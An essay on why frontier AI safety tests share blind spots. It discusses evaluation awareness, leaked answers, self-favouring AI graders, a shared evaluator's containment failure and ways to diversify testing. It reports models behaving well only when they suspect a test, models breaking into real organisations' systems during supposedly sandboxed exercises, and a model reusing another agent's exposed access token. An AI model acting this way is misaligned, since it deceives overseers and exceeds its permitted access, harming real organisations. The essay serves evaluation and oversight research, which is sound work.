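By February 2026, Anthropic's models had become too capable for most of its autonomy tests, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. To assess the risk from automated AI research, the company relied instead on a survey of how its staff used Opus 4.6. METR (2026) found that the survey had too few participants and answer options to provide much evidence about the risk, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Anthropic had also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it.

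In August, Anthropic wrote that its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities" (Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). It still judged that AI had not doubled the pace of research, but with less confidence than before (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns*, 2026). Less than three months later, it announced that it had met its threshold for automated research. Gemini 3.1 Pro's average score on RE-Bench was already above that of a human-written solution in February, so Google DeepMind may soon face the same difficulty with its tests.

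### Weaknesses that affect many tests

Tests that have no questions in common can still share some weaknesses. One arises from what METR calls "evaluation awareness", an AI system's ability to detect that it is in an evaluation. Muse Spark showed the highest rate of evaluation awareness that Apollo Research had observed, according to Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report*. A model that behaved well only when it suspected a test could pass every test that looked like one, whichever company had written it, so the correlation between the tests would be close to 1 for that danger.

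Anthropic argued in its August report that evaluation awareness only partly undermines its assessments of model behaviour. Zvi Mowshowitz disagrees in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), arguing that the assessments would be least reliable for a dangerously misaligned model, the case that matters most.

A model that remembers leaked answers to a test of hacking ability seems more capable than it is, so its developer is likely to be too cautious. On a test of honesty or refusal, leaked answers make a model seem safer than it is. Internet access makes leaks worse because a model can look for answers during the test. Context Studios' *Claude Opus 4.6 Eval Integrity Crisis* reports that the model listed known benchmarks from memory, and that Anthropic's engineers questioned whether fixed tests "remain reliable when run in web-enabled environments". Any developer that runs a public test with internet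 access has the same problem.

AI graders are another shared weakness. Kim and colleagues found that a model used as a judge overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from its own company, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have made the same mistake. Goel and colleagues compared nine judges' scores for 39 models and found that every judge favoured models similar to itself, even after allowing for accuracy. For example, one of Alibaba's Qwen models gave a smaller Qwen model 71% and Meta's Llama 67%, although Llama was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the questions (51% to 41%). A company can reduce this bias by using a rival's model as the grader, but it can't eliminate it if the best models increasingly make the same mistakes.

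### One evaluator's mistake at three developers

The clearest example of a shared fault comes from Irregular, an outside evaluator whose exercises for Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta included some that should have been cut off from the internet but were not. Anthropic reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models broke into three real organisations' systems after being told that they were in a simulation without internet access. OpenAI (2026) reported that one of its models had attacked a real website with the same name as a fictional target, and a similar coincidence had misled Claude. Irregular called Meta's case the "exact same evaluation-environment issue", according to Cyber Daily.

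SecurityWeek reports that the earliest known incident was in January 2026, but Anthropic found the problem only in July, after OpenAI's disclosure of the attack on Hugging Face prompted it to review 141,006 of its own test runs. A security expert quoted in *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit* (Osmonbekov, 2026) was surprised that the developers had not been monitoring the models in real time.

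Sharing an evaluator exposed developers to the same fault, but it also helped a warning pass between them. Anthropic told Irregular what it had found on 27 July, and Irregular notified OpenAI two days later. If three developers had had separate faults, each might have had to discover its own.

The mistake concerned containment, so it does not prove that Irregular's measurements were wrong. Using different evaluators would not have prevented every incident that summer. EDRM's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* (2026) points out that Irregular had no part in the Hugging Face attack or in an incident during a test of Moonshot's Kimi, and that controls failed at different points.

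Anthropic's first review missed a fourth incident, which the company found while preparing material for an investigation by METR. Anthropic then used Claude to read 9.2 million transcripts that a simpler scan had flagged. No human team could have read that many, but Claude may miss warning signs in another Claude model's behaviour that it would also miss in its own. METR's investigation is therefore a useful check, provided its staff read some of the transcripts themselves.

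### Dangers outside every list

A developer can test only for a danger that someone has thought of. If nobody has, every test will miss it, so the chance of a joint miss is 100% whatever the correlation between tests. Stelling and colleagues' scores showed that most companies have no good way to find such dangers.

Mowshowitz makes a related criticism of Anthropic's August report, in which Anthropic lists eight ways a misaligned model could contribute to a catastrophe and argues that the risk from them is low. He thinks this is weak evidence about the risk from a ninth way, because Anthropic designed its defences with those eight in mind. The report also focuses on intentional harm, whereas he thinks most of the harm in OpenAI's summer incidents was a side effect of what the models were trying to do.

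Standard test set-ups can also hide the danger that one model will take advantage of what another has done. RAND researchers saw a model save time and money by building on a different model's progress in attacking the same system. Similarly, in the British institute's tests in July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token that another company's agent had left exposed online. A tester who gives every model a fresh copy of the target would never see this behaviour, however difficult the tasks were.

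### How to make tests less alike

Regulators could require a common minimum and encourage developers and governments to add private tests. The minimum would help most at the companies with failing grades, while the private tests would be harder to leak and could cover different dangers. Both parts already exist in early forms. Axios reported in July that Anthropic was working with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others on a shared benchmark for how much harm a jailbreak makes possible, and that American agencies had until 1 August to establish a classified process for testing frontier models.

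Secrecy alone does not make tests independent, as Knight and Leveson's programmers showed. A second set of virology questions may have the same weaknesses as the first even if nobody outside the company has seen it. Standardising how companies report their tests would be safer than standardising what the tests contain. If every developer disclosed the number of attempts, the tools, the safeguards and the human baseline, outsiders could judge different tests without every developer having to use the same one.

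Rotating evaluators would give each new team a chance to find what the last one missed. If three independent evaluators each had a 20% chance of missing a danger that persisted across successive models, the chance that all three would miss it would be 0.8%. The gain is smaller if the new team keeps the old tools. The evaluator Frontier Security, for example, ran the Kimi test on the British institute's benchmark software. A new team also needs time to learn the developer's systems, and overlapping appointments would preserve more of that knowledge than replacing one evaluator with another.

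Open-ended testing is better at finding dangers that nobody has listed, because a person or an AI agent can follow up on anything strange. Different testers also notice different faults, as OpenAI and Anthropic found when they tested each other's models. Its results are harder to repeat and compare than benchmark scores, so it works best for finding problems that standard tests can then cover.

Knight and Leveson doubted that chance would produce enough diversity. They pointed to hardware designers, who work out how several components could fail together and then change the designs. An AI developer could similarly choose methods with different weaknesses, such as a benchmark, a controlled trial with people and monitoring of real use. A model that recognises artificial tasks might mislead testers on the benchmark, but it would have fewer clues that it was being evaluated in ordinary conversations.

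Checking whether this worked would require more detailed data than companies usually publish. Two models that each solve half the problems in a benchmark may have failed on the same half or on opposite halves, and readers can't tell which from the overall scores. Goel and colleagues therefore want developers to release each model's answers to individual questions. The Stanford AIMS Lab has published such results for eight models on Cybench's 40 problems.

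### Telling a blind spot from an absent danger

When a model passes another similar test, testers still cannot tell whether the danger is absent or the tests share a blind spot. They could learn more by training a dangerous behaviour into some models and checking whether the tests find it. This would also let them estimate ρ, the correlation between the tests' misses. If two tests each missed 20 of 100 planted behaviours and both missed the same 12, ρ would be (0.12 − 0.04)/0.16, or 0.5. The planted behaviours would have to resemble real ones, because tests that catch a crude imitation may still miss a subtle danger.

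Testers can also try harder to elicit an ability. If the score stays low as they add attempts, tools and fine-tuning, the model probably lacks the ability. If the score keeps rising, as it did on the British institute's simulated network attack, they have not found the model's limit.

Evidence from outside the developer's own tests is valuable because it is less likely to share their flaws. METR thought that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, but accepted that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. METR based this judgment on its own evaluations and on the lack of public reports that the model had automated research in any key field. In a separate review of sabotage risk, METR said it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

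A lack of reports is useful evidence only if someone would have noticed the harm. A model that had automated a whole field of research would be hard to keep secret. But when Claude broke into real computer systems during the Irregular tests, neither Anthropic nor the first two organisations it was able to contact had noticed.
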